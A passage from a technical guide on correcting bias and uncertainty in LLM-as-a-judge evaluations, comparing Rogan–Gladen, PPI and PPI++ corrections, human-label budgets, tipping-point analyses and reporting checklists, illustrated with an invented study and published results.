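Now suppose specificity falls to 0.80 in the treated arm, so the judge flags 32% of the answers there. If people have rated only control answers, the team has to use the control arm's error rates for the treated arm too. The treated arm's corrected rate is then (0.32 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.70 = 31.4%, and the training appears to have made the model slightly worse. With the treated arm's own error rates, the result is (0.32 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.60 = 20%, the correct rate.

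Using one set of error rates for both arms is called shared calibration. The specificity terms cancel when the team subtracts one corrected rate from the other, which leaves

corrected difference = measured difference / J

Shared calibration can therefore only enlarge the measured difference. This corrects attenuation, but it also enlarges any distortion from unequal errors, and it cannot correct a wrong sign as long as J is positive. In the example, a false rise of 1 point becomes 1.4 points. In the earlier case, where the training had no effect but the judge's sensitivity fell to 0.60, a false improvement of 6 points becomes 8.6. Arm-specific calibration avoids this, but it requires human ratings from every arm.

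### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the judge's average directly, without estimating sensitivity or specificity. With yes counted as 1 and no as 0, it is

estimate = judge's average on the other answers + average of (human rating − judge's rating) in the calibration set

Suppose people rate 200 of the treated answers, and the judge's specificity is again 0.80. The judge wrongly flags 32 of the 200 and misses 8, so it overstates the rate by 24 in 200, or 12 percentage points. Subtracting 12 from the measured 32% gives 20%. PPI estimates each arm's net error in this way and removes it. It also works for graded ratings. In the earlier example with three grades, the judge overstated the control average by 0.10 and the treated average by 0.25. Subtracting these errors gives the true averages, 0.60 and 0.50.

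If the judge is poor, the gap between human and judge varies so much from answer to answer that PPI can be less precise than the human ratings alone. *PPI++* (2023) adds a weight to prevent this:

estimate = human average + weight × (judge's average on the other answers − judge's average in the calibration set)

The difference in brackets shows whether the calibration set happens to contain a larger share of flagged answers than the rest. Suppose people call 33% of the control answers in the calibration set misleading, and the judge flags 34% of those answers but only 31% of the others. The calibration set probably has slightly too many misleading answers, so the estimate should come down from 33%. With a weight of 1, which is plain PPI, it comes down by the full 3 points to 30%. With a weight of 0, the judge's flags are ignored and the estimate stays at 33%. PPI++ uses the weight that makes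 the estimate most precise, here about 0.41, which gives 31.8%.

Algebra in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, by James Fiedler, implies that the Rogan–Gladen correction is equivalent to using the same formula with a weight of 1/J. That weight is 1.43 for this judge and gives 28.7%. The next table shows the 95% margin of error for the difference between the arms at each weight, assuming that people rate 200 answers in each arm, the judge's errors are equal, and the arms are independent.

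| Method | Weight | Judge rates 300 other answers per arm | Judge rates 50,000 other answers per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings alone | 0 | ±8.4 points | ±8.4 points |
| PPI++ | 0.4 (300 answers) or 0.6 to 0.7 (50,000) | ±7.2 points | ±6.2 points |
| PPI | 1 | ±9.9 points | ±6.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, each arm's own error rates | 1.43 | ±13.7 points | ±9.2 points |

With 300 other answers, the Rogan–Gladen interval would typically run from about −24 to +4 points, so the team could not rule out that the training has no effect, although it could with the human ratings alone. If the team also includes the judge's verdicts on the calibration answers in its average, the Rogan–Gladen margin falls to about 8.9 points, which is still no better than using only the human ratings.

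A small J makes the corrected difference noisy, because dividing by J multiplies every chance fluctuation in the judge's rates by 1/J. This weight is about 1.4 when J is 0.70 and 10 when J is 0.10. PPI++ instead shrinks the judge's weight towards zero as the judge becomes less informative.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen whenever J is positive and the judge is imperfect. For yes/no ratings, they also showed that a well-tuned PPI++ is as precise as any such correction can be. In their simulations with sensitivity and specificity both at 0.60, Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

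They then used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two anonymous chatbots, to estimate how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rivals. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, and a random 10% of the votes formed the calibration set. The 90% intervals averaged 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen, 35 to 44 with PPI, and 27 to 30 with PPI++. Each calibration set had only 41 to 49 votes, but by the usual formula those votes alone would have given an interval no wider than about 26 points. Even the best correction apparently did not narrow the interval, because J was only 0.14 to 0.46.

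### What the calibration set must have in common with the study

The methods also differ in what they require of the calibration set. Rogan–Gladen requires the judge to have the same sensitivity and specificity on the calibration set as on the answers being corrected, but the share of misleading answers may differ between the two. PPI and PPI++ require the calibration set to be a random sample of the same arm's answers, so that the average gap between human and judge ratings is the same in the sample as in the whole arm.

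The difference matters if the team deliberately adds misleading answers to measure sensitivity better. Suppose half of the control answers in the calibration set are misleading. The judge flags 45% of that set, 5 points too few, so PPI adds 5 points to the measured 31% and arrives at 36%. Rogan–Gladen still gives 30%. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation that kept the true rate in the study at 50% and varied the rate in the calibration set from 25% to 75%. PPI was biased whenever the two rates differed, and Rogan–Gladen was not.

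That advantage depends on the added answers being as hard to judge as the real ones. Inserted falsehoods would probably make the corrected rate too low, and misleading answers chosen for their difficulty would make it too high. If the judge's error rates depend on something visible, such as length, Lee and colleagues suggest correcting short and long answers separately and averaging the results. A random sample from each arm is the simplest way to meet both sets of requirements. None of these methods can correct for mistakes in the human ratings.

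### How many human ratings a correction needs

A corrected rate is uncertain because both the judge's verdicts and the calibration set are samples. Teams often leave out the second source. For Rogan–Gladen, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[measured rate × (1 − measured rate) / n + (1 − true rate)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / m0 + true rate² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / m1] / J²

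where n is the number of answers that only the judge rates, and m0 and m1 are the numbers of calibration answers without and with the property. Additional judge verdicts reduce only the first term. With 200 human ratings in the control arm, the other two terms keep the margin of error at about 6.6 points or more, however many answers the judge rates.

Lee and colleagues build their interval on this formula, with small adjustments for small samples. In their simulations, the interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while an interval around the raw rate almost never did. In one example, a judge with a specificity of 0.70 and a sensitivity of 0.90 flags 30% of a very large set of outputs. They estimate that an interval narrower than 10 percentage points would require about 200 human labels in this case.

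A judge with that specificity would flag 30% of outputs even if none had the property, so the corrected rate here is zero. This makes the example favourable, because the interval is cut off at zero and loses its lower half. If the judge flagged 50%, the corrected rate would be 33%, and 200 labels split evenly between outputs with and without the property would give an interval about 21 points wide. Narrowing it to less than 10 points would take about 900 labels. On Chatbot Arena votes, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 10% of the votes used for calibration, the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

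The noise that correction adds can also outweigh the bias it removes. Lee and colleagues ranked six chatbots by win rate in 100 random splits of the data. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw rates never gave the right order, while the corrected rates gave it in 37 splits. With GPT-4.1, the raw rates gave the right order in 86 splits and the corrected rates in 46. When 40% of the votes were used for calibration, correction helped GPT-4.1 too, raising the number of correct rankings from 61 to 75.

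Instead of correcting the judge's ratings, people could spend the same effort rating a random sample of outputs themselves. Lee and colleagues calculated when the corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than these human ratings alone, assuming the judge can rate unlimited outputs for free. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85, and the true rate must not be too close to 0% or 100%. When both are 0.90, for example, the judge helps only if the true rate is between 17% and 83%, and many safety failures are rarer than that.

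Lee and colleagues then placed real judges on this map. None of the seven they tried on Chatbot Arena beat human ratings alone, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini did beat human ratings alone on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions. They point out that the advantage depends on the task as well as the judge.

With newer judges, correction still rarely saves human labels. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, had each of eight models judge the answers of the other seven on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with an answer key. A Rogan–Gladen correction would need fewer human labels than direct checking in only 6 of the 56 judge–model pairs, and in none of the pairs on MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images. Even these counts favor correction, because they assume the ideal mix of right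 and wrong answers in the calibration set and ignore the effort of finding those answers.

The judge's accuracy did not reliably predict these savings. GPT-5.5 judged Llama 3.1 8B with 89% accuracy and reduced the number of human labels needed by about a third. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5 with 84% accuracy, but correcting its verdicts would take four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. GPT-5.5's answers were right about 80% of the time, so a judge could score well by accepting most of them. Because running the judge also costs money, using it in the six favourable pairs saved money only if a human label cost more than a break-even price, which ranged from about $0.09 to $21.55.

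### At most twice the labels

The studies by Lee and by Choi tested Rogan–Gladen. PPI++ should do no worse than human ratings alone in a large sample, so what matters there is how much it saves. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that for yes/no ratings the answer depends only on the correlation r between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. With unlimited judge verdicts, each human rating is worth at most

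1 / (1 − r²)

ratings. In the invented study, r² is 0.48 in the control arm and 0.43 in the treated arm, so 200 human ratings are worth at most about 385 and 350.

Their main result is that this factor cannot exceed two when the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it evaluates. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the judge makes 10 mistakes in grading them. Even if the judge rejects all 10 wrong answers, its mistakes are then 10 right answers that it also rejects, so half of its rejections are false. The factor is then 1.8. A team that evaluates a model stronger than its judge can therefore save at most half of its human labels, whichever unbiased correction it uses.

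On MMLU and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found factors below two, and often well below two on MMLU, except when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker LLaMA 2 7B. The proof still applies even though these models are old.

This limit assumes that judging is about as hard as answering. Checking an answer can be much easier than producing it, for example when the judge has the facts and the model did not. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to four. In the paper's experiments, using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes/no verdicts also helped somewhat.

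The factor is even lower when failures are rare. If 2% of answers were misleading, the judge in the invented study would have an r² of about 0.10, and each human rating would count as only 1.1 ratings.

### A comparison with known answers

Fiedler tested these corrections on differences between models, where the danger of shared calibration is greatest. The test used the MMLU-Pro answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B described earlier. A random third of the questions formed the calibration set, with the answer key in place of human ratings. For shared calibration, Fiedler estimated the error rates from Qwen's answers alone, as if Qwen were an existing model with labels and Gemma a new one without. To compute the intervals, Fiedler resampled the questions 10,000 times, keeping both models' answers to each question together, and repeated the whole correction each time.

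In biology, Gemma was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate (+0.048). The table gives its estimated lead in points, with 95% intervals.

| Estimate | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, each model's own error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
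| PPI++, same number of labels as shared calibration | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |
| PPI++, twice as many labels | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | +13.3 (+8.2 to +18.5) |

Shared calibration made a result with the wrong sign two to three times as large because it divides by J. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers, and −12.7 / 0.38 is about −33. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, which made the interval too wide to be useful.

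PPI++ got the direction of the difference right but not its size, and three of its four intervals exclude the true value. Because J is so low, PPI++ gives the judge's verdicts on Gemma almost no weight and relies on the calibration questions, on which Gemma probably did better than on the rest. Both judges' estimates used the same calibration questions, so their agreement on a lead of about 14 points does not make that figure more credible.

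Before sharing calibration between two models, Fiedler proposes estimating J separately for each and subtracting one from the other. If the judge works equally well on both, the difference should be near zero. In biology it was −0.29 for Mistral Large and −0.35 for Gemma 4 31B, and both intervals excluded zero, so the check would have shown that the shared estimate could not be trusted.

Shared calibration can be wrong even when the models pass the check, as it was on the math questions. The differences in J were −0.12 and −0.03, with intervals that included zero. The true difference between the models was +0.3 points, but shared calibration gave −8.9 and −5.7, and both of those intervals excluded zero. PPI++ gave estimates between −0.4 and −0.9, with intervals that contained the true value. Its intervals also contained the true values in law and engineering, where the shared calibration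 estimates ranged from −8.1 to +20.8 points and the true differences were 2.6 and 1.2.

The check can fail even with unlimited data, because J adds sensitivity and specificity together. Suppose that in the treated arm of the invented study, specificity falls to 0.80 while sensitivity rises to 0.90. J is still 0.70, so the difference in J is exactly zero. The judge now flags 34% of the treated answers, and the control arm's error rates turn this into 34.3%, when the true rate is 20%. Fiedler's own formula for the error from borrowed rates contains the reason:

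error = (true rate × difference in J − difference in specificity) / J of the arm that supplied the rates

Here the first term is zero and the second is 0.10, so the result is 0.10 / 0.70, or 14.3 points. A team should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately, as well as J.

All of these checks need human ratings from both arms, so shared calibration saves less labour than it seems to. Once a team has those ratings, using them for arm-specific PPI++ is usually better. Shared calibration makes most sense for a series of later comparisons between similar models, after the team has shown that the judge's error rates are stable across those models.

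### When to correct, and when not to

Correction is worthwhile when the judge has a moderate to high J in both arms and the team has a random sample of human ratings from each arm. PPI++ with arm-specific calibration is the best default. Rogan–Gladen is useful mainly when the share of misleading answers in the calibration set differs from the share in the study. The team should choose the method before it sees the results, as with a cutoff.

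With few human ratings, it may help to accept a little bias to reduce noise. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) limit the judge's error rates to a range that the calibration set supports, then find the failure rate that best fits all the ratings. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when human ratings were scarce, but even a 30% reduction does not make estimates from a small calibration set as accurate as those from a large one.

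If J is low in either arm, or failures are rare, the team should report the human ratings alone. It can make the estimate from those ratings more precise by choosing which answers to rate. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence and drew 200 answers from the groups in proportion to their size. Their estimate of its accuracy was typically off by 2.5 points. A plain random sample of 200 would be off by about 2.8 points, and taking equal numbers from each group raised the error to 4.6. Grouping in proportion to size helped even though the stated confidence was often wrong, because the estimate used it only to sort the answers.

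Sometimes neither the judge nor the available human ratings can support a claim. Suppose the team in the invented study wanted to show an improvement of 2 or 3 points instead of 10. Without the judge, the team would need about 3,550 human ratings per arm for a margin of 2 points at similar rates. With unlimited judge verdicts and PPI++, it would still need about 1,900. If it had only 200 per arm, it could not establish an improvement that small with any correction.

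## Reporting what the ratings can and cannot show

Some error remains even after a human check and a correction, and many teams publish without doing either. Readers therefore depend on the limitations reported in the paper. The caveat "LLM ratings may be biased" applies to every LLM judge, so it doesn't help readers decide how far to trust a particular result.

### Writing a useful limitation

A useful limitation names the likely error, the direction in which it would push the result, its possible size and the conclusion it threatens. If the team in the invented study had human ratings for the control arm only, it could write:

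> The new training makes answers sound more cautious, and the judge may overlook misleading statements in cautious answers, which would exaggerate the improvement. The judge caught 80% of misleading answers in the control arm. If it caught only 57% in the treated arm, the training could have had no effect.

With 200 human-rated answers from each arm, the team could replace the last two sentences:

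In the treated arm, the judge caught 32 of the 40 misleading answers in the human-rated sample (80%, 95% interval 65% to 90%), the same share as in the control arm. If the true share in the treated arm is 65%, the training reduced misleading answers by about 4.5 points instead of 10.

The yes/no scale needs its own statement. "A binary rating may miss nuance" is as empty as the sentence about bias. Suppose the human raters also graded each misleading answer in the sample as partly or seriously misleading. The team could then write:

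The judge marked answers only as misleading or not, so its ratings do not show whether the remaining misleading answers are more or less serious than before. Human graders rated 15% of control answers and 14% of treated answers as seriously misleading, a fall of 1 point (95% interval from a fall of 8 to a rise of 6). The study supports the claim that the training reduces the number of misleading answers, but not that it prevents serious ones.

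Without those grades, the team should say that the ratings could understate or overstate the training's effect. The training might have made the remaining misleading answers milder, or it might have removed only the mild ones.

### Tipping-point analysis

The 57% in the first statement comes from a tipping-point analysis, which calculates how large an error would have to be to overturn a conclusion. The team assumes that the training had no effect, so that 30% of answers are misleading in both arms. It then looks for error rates in the treated arm that would still produce the measured 24%:

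sensitivity × 0.30 + false-alarm rate × 0.70 = 0.24

If the false-alarm rate is 10%, as in the control arm, sensitivity must be 0.17 / 0.30, or about 0.57. If sensitivity is 0.80, the first term already equals 0.24, so the false-alarm rate must be 0%. Smaller changes in both would also be enough, such as a sensitivity of 0.68 with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

A drop in false alarms alone is unlikely to explain the fall from 31% to 24%. False alarms add 7 points to the measured rate when 70% of answers are sound, so the judge would have to stop making them altogether. A drop in the judge's sensitivity is more plausible, because cautious wording could easily hide a misleading statement.

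A human check can test both explanations. With 200 rated answers from the treated arm, the interval for sensitivity runs from 0.65 to 0.90, which excludes 0.57. The judge wrongly flags 16 of the 160 sound answers, so the interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 6% to 16%, which excludes zero. If only 50 answers were rated, and the judge caught 8 of the 10 misleading ones, the interval for sensitivity would run from 0.49 to 0.94. That interval includes 0.57, so the smaller check could not rule out the first explanation.

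Checking the two error rates separately can fail to rule out some combinations of them. The corrected difference accounts for every combination at once. With 200 human ratings per arm and PPI++, the estimated fall is 10 points, with an interval from about 3 to 17, so the team can reject the hypothesis that the training had no effect.

A stronger claim has a closer tipping point. If the team claims that misleading answers fell by at least 5 points, a sensitivity of 0.66 in the treated arm would put that claim in doubt, and the check with 200 answers does not quite exclude that value.

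### Mislabelled refusals

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, published an analysis of this kind for a study of the effects of chatbot refusals. The same model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers nearly identical prompts. Kireyev used this variation in public conversation logs to estimate how much a refusal changes the chance that the user sends another message. Of 19 combinations of model and conversation pool, 13 had enough data for the main results. In seven of those, a refusal lowered the chance by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points.

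In Kireyev's study, an LLM judge decided which responses were refusals, so its mistakes could put conversations in the wrong group. Kireyev's limitation statement is a good example of how to report this problem. It focuses on mistakes related to the user's next action, because only those could reverse the effect. It identifies soft refusals, which decline part of a request and help with the rest, as a likely source of these mistakes, and refers to an analysis of how many mistakes would overturn each result.

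One way to overturn a result is for some labelled refusals to have been ordinary answers. In the worst case, none of the users who got those answers continued. The tipping point is then

share of labelled refusals that must be wrong = 1 − (rate of continuing after a refusal / expected rate without one)

For the March 2023 version of GPT-4, the published figures imply that about 16.5% of users continued after a labelled refusal and 33.9% continued without one, which gives a tipping point of 51%. If 51 of every 100 labelled refusals were really answers, and all of the 16.5 users who continued were among the 49 true refusals, the rate after a true refusal would be about 34%, the same as without a refusal.

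The opposite mistake is labelling a refusal as an answer. Kireyev compared the labels with those of a second judge, WildGuard, to see how common either mistake might be. The table shows four of the seven results.

| Model | Effect of a refusal | Labelled refusals that must be wrong | Disputed by second judge | Labelled answers that must be wrong | Disputed by second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
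| GPT-4 (March 2023) | −17.4 points | 51.3% | 11.7% | 20.8% | 0.7% |
| Vicuna-33B | −11.9 points | 40.2% | 18.4% | 14.4% | 1.5% |
| Vicuna-13B | −7.1 points | 24.0% | 9.3% | 9.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o (riskier prompts) | −2.9 points | 28.9% | 12.5% | 3.1% | 2.4% |

The result for GPT-4 looks robust. The results for Vicuna-13B and GPT-4o are less so, because the second judge disputed the labels on nearly as many answers as it would take to cancel the effect. These tipping points assume the worst case, in which every user who got an overlooked refusal then sent another message.

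The simple formula can also overstate how robust an effect is. When Kireyev changed the labels and reran the whole analysis for two models, the effect disappeared earlier than the formula predicted, at 24.5% instead of 28.9% for GPT-4o and at 17.6% instead of 31.5% for the January 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. A team whose estimate involves more than subtracting two rates should therefore rerun its analysis with altered labels.

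Kireyev also repeated the study using only WildGuard's labels. The effects remained clear for the three GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo versions, but the effect for Vicuna-13B shrank from −7.1 to −1.8 points, with an interval that included zero.

The main weakness is that the second judge was also a model. Two judges can make the same mistake, as those in Kohli's panel often did, so the disputed share may understate the true error rate. A few hundred human labels would have given a more reliable figure to compare with the tipping points.

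### Null results

Two of Kireyev's estimates show why a null result needs an interval. The estimated effect of a refusal was +0.3 points for both Llama-13B, a model with no chat training, and Claude Instant 1. But the interval ran from −1.2 to +1.8 for Llama and from −29.4 to +29.9 for Claude, so only the Llama interval is narrow enough to rule out a large effect. Kireyev left Claude out of the main results because it had too little data.

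A paper that finds no difference should also state the smallest difference its design could reliably detect, calculated before the results are in. For the invented study, with 500 answers per arm and 80% power, that is a measured fall of about 8 points. Because the judge's errors shrink differences to 70% of their true size, this means a true fall of about 11 points. The team should report the true figure, since readers care about misleading answers rather than the judge's verdicts.

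Suppose the judge had flagged 31% of control answers and 29% of treated ones. "The training had no significant effect" would be accurate but uninformative. The team could instead write that the study had an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 11 points, and that its results are compatible with anything from a fall of 11 points to a rise of 5, if the judge's errors are equal in both arms. Readers would then be less likely to take the result as proof that the training doesn't work.

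### Uncertainty from the choice of judge and prompt

Even the narrow interval for Llama-13B depended on the judge. With WildGuard's labels, the estimate moved from +0.3 to −2.4 points, outside the original interval. That interval accounted for random variation in which conversations were in the logs, but not for the choice of judge.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, separates these sources of uncertainty by having several judges rate the same items under several prompts. In simplified form, the variance of an average rating is

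item variance / number of items + prompt variance / number of prompts + judge variance / number of judges + interactions

The interactions cover cases such as a judge that is harsh only on particular items. A standard interval includes only the first term. Adding items shrinks that term but not the terms for prompts and judges, so the interval narrows around a value that depends on one judge and one prompt.

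In Messing's simulation, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so 42% of the time with few items and 7% with many. Using three prompts and allowing for the differences between them raised the rate to around 55%, and adding three judges raised it to about 85%. Messing adapted the settings from one example for illustration, so the problem may be smaller in other studies.

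In real ratings, the largest source of variance depends on the task. Messing collected 50,760 ratings for a 141-item safety test, using three judges, five prompts, three randomness settings and eight repetitions. Disagreement between judges about particular items accounted for 44% of the variance, while prompt wording and randomness each accounted for less than 5%. The prompts were close variants, so 5% is probably too low for prompts that differ more. Relying on a single judge increased the variance of the result by 55%.

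The scale also affects how much judges differ. Overall differences between judges made up 1.7% of the variance when they rated the ideology of single texts from 1 to 5, and 20.7% when they chose between two texts. The two tasks also asked judges about different things, so the scale may not explain the whole gap.

A judge that is equally harsh on both arms distorts a comparison between them less. The important quantity is how much the measured difference changes from one judge or prompt to another. Suppose that in the invented study the difference has a standard deviation of 3 points across reasonable combinations of judge and prompt. The table gives the 95% margin of error for the 7-point fall.

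| Answers per arm | Judge–prompt combinations | Margin counting answers only | Margin counting both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | ±5.5 points | ±8.1 points |
| 5,000 | 1 | ±1.7 points | ±6.1 points |
| 500 | 3 | ±5.5 points | ±6.5 points |

With one judge and one prompt, the wider interval includes zero. With an average over three judge-prompt combinations, the interval excludes zero. This averaging narrows the margin nearly as much as collecting ten times as many answers would. If the team used 5,000 answers per arm and reported ±1.7 points, its interval would contain the average over all such combinations only about 42% of the time.

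A team can estimate this variation by rerunning its ratings with two or three other judges and prompts. With so few combinations the estimate is rough, but the team can list all the results so readers can see the spread.

Sometimes a single judge is the right choice. Messing gives the example of a safety team that plans to deploy one particular model as its classifier and needs to know how that model behaves. This reason does not justify using a single judge in a study that makes a claim about misleading answers in general.

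Unreported variation also lets researchers choose a flattering result. Messing compares searching through prompts and judges for a better score to p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and publish the one that gives the result they want. A paper should therefore state how many prompts and judges the team tried.

### What published studies report

Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, examined what researchers report when they use language models to measure social concepts. They searched 2,143 papers published in eight leading journals between 2022 and late 2025, and found 50 such measurements in 27 of them. Almost all the measurements involved labelling text. The review mostly excluded studies of the models' own behaviour, so it shows the standards of a related field.

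The papers reported no validation for eight of the 50 measurements. Some of those papers validated their other measurements, so the researchers evidently knew how. In one study, a model labeled headlines for four concepts, but the researchers checked only the labels for the concept most central to their question.

Researchers usually checked the LLM's ratings against ratings they treated as correct, which came from people for 30 measurements. These checks varied in quality. In one, people rated 50 of 68,000 posts, and papers covering six measurements did not report how well the human raters agreed. To compare the LLM's ratings with the reference ratings, researchers mostly used raw agreement or a correlation, neither of which shows whether errors favour one group.

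Definitions were often missing too. For 29 measurements, the researchers named the concept in a word or short phrase without defining it. In one prompt, they asked whether a post was offensive but did not explain what counted as offensive. Many papers also left out the exact prompt, the model version or the settings.

Only four papers explained how the model's text became a number or category, and few discussed refusals. One team discarded posts that triggered a content filter, and another repeated the request until the model gave a number. Either choice can bias a comparison. Suppose the judge in the invented study rated every treated answer but declined to rate 20 control answers that it would otherwise have flagged. Dropping those 20 would lower the control rate from 31% to 28% and the measured improvement from 7 points to 4.

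Desai and colleagues also found that 28 of the 42 validated measurements had only one kind of supporting evidence. The most common kind is agreement with human ratings, but a judge that agrees with those ratings can also repeat their errors. Checking whether the judge confuses the concept with a related one would add a different kind of evidence. For example, the team in the invented study could give the judge answers that are vague or rude but not misleading, and see whether it flags them as misleading.

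### What a paper should contain

Several published proposals overlap only in part. Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* ends with seven items:

1. State whether the results are raw or corrected, and name the correction.
2. Distinguish estimates for one model from comparisons between models.
3. Describe the calibration set, its size and whether the models share it.
4. Give confidence intervals and explain which sources of chance they include.
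5. Report sensitivity, specificity and J, with intervals.
6. For comparisons, report the difference in J, with an interval.
7. Weaken the claim if these figures look bad.

Of the three proposals discussed here, only this one deals directly with errors in each arm. Two arms can have equal J values but unequal errors, so a paper should also give sensitivity and specificity for each arm, or the four counts. The list also assumes that readers know which judge and prompt produced the ratings.

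Desai and colleagues fill that gap by recommending that researchers publish the exact prompt, model version, settings and method of extracting answers, define the concept precisely, and use several kinds of validation. They do not insist on putting the full definition in the prompt, because a detailed definition sometimes makes a model perform worse. But the paper needs to include it so that readers can judge whether the ratings match it.

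Google's October 2026 guidance is mainly about auditing the judge. According to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), it recommends rating the same outputs repeatedly to test stability, comparing the judge with human experts using statistics that correct for chance, and using at least two models. It also suggests having separate judges score separate criteria, so that polished writing doesn't raise the accuracy score. Like Norman and colleagues' protocol, it doesn't include comparing errors between arms.

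None of the three lists includes the smallest detectable difference or blinding of the human raters. The table below combines those two items with the most useful ones from the lists, and is filled in for the invented study.

| Item | What the team reports |
|---|---|
| Judge | Exact model version, dates, settings and number of runs |
| Prompt | Full text, and how many versions the team tried |
| Scale and cutoff | Yes or no, the definition of "misleading", and how the team treated missing verdicts in each arm |
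| Human sample | Both arms' answers to 200 random questions; two raters and a third for disagreements; none of them knew the arm or the judge's verdict |
| Errors, control arm | 48 caught, 12 missed, 14 false alarms, 126 correctly passed |
| Errors, treated arm | 32 caught, 8 missed, 16 false alarms, 144 correctly passed |
| Raw difference | −7 points (95% interval −12.5 to −1.5) |
| Corrected difference | −10 points (−17 to −3), using PPI++ with each arm's own ratings |
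| Not in these intervals | Choice of judge and prompt; mistakes in the human ratings |
| Smallest detectable difference | A true fall of about 11 points for the raw comparison |

The team should report both the raw and the corrected difference, because a large gap between them means that the result depends on the correction. It should also publish the individual verdicts and human ratings if it can, so that others can try a different correction.

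### The cost of validation

Researchers use LLM judges because they are cheap, and a full human check removes much of that advantage. In the invented study, having two raters score each of the 400 answers would take about 27 hours at two minutes per rating, not counting the time to settle disagreements. If the answers are about medicine or law, the raters may have to be professionals. A team that tests a new prompt every day can't do this each time.

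Much of what a paper should contain costs almost nothing. Publishing the prompt and model version is free, and a tipping-point analysis takes a few lines of arithmetic. Extra judges are also cheap. Messing's 50,760 safety ratings cost about $12, and Kireyev paid about $0.30 to label 1,000 conversations. In Messing's projections for the safety test, three judges and three prompts without repetition cut the standard error by 49% compared with one judge and one prompt. The full design cost far more and reduced the error by only another 3%.

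Human ratings cost more than model ratings, but model ratings cannot fully replace them. A team can spread the cost by checking one judge thoroughly and reusing it for similar comparisons, collecting a small new sample of human ratings each time to see whether the judge's errors have changed. A team that cannot afford even this should make a weaker claim.

For exploratory work, such as choosing which of several prompts to develop further, a reasonable minimum is:

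- Publish or record the judge's version, the full prompt, the scale and the raw rates with intervals.
- Have one person rate 50 answers from each arm without knowing the arm or the verdict, and record the four counts for each.
- Repeat the ratings with a second judge from another developer and with a reworded prompt.
- Calculate the tipping point for the main result.

The human part takes a little over three hours at two minutes per answer. It can detect only gross failures, because the margin of error for the difference between the arms' net errors is about 14 points, twice the measured fall in the invented study. The team should report the result with that limit: "The judge flagged 31% of control answers and 24% of treated answers. A small human check found no gross difference in the judge's errors between the two arms, but could not rule out one large enough to explain the fall." The team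 needs the larger check before anyone uses that result to decide whether to release a model.
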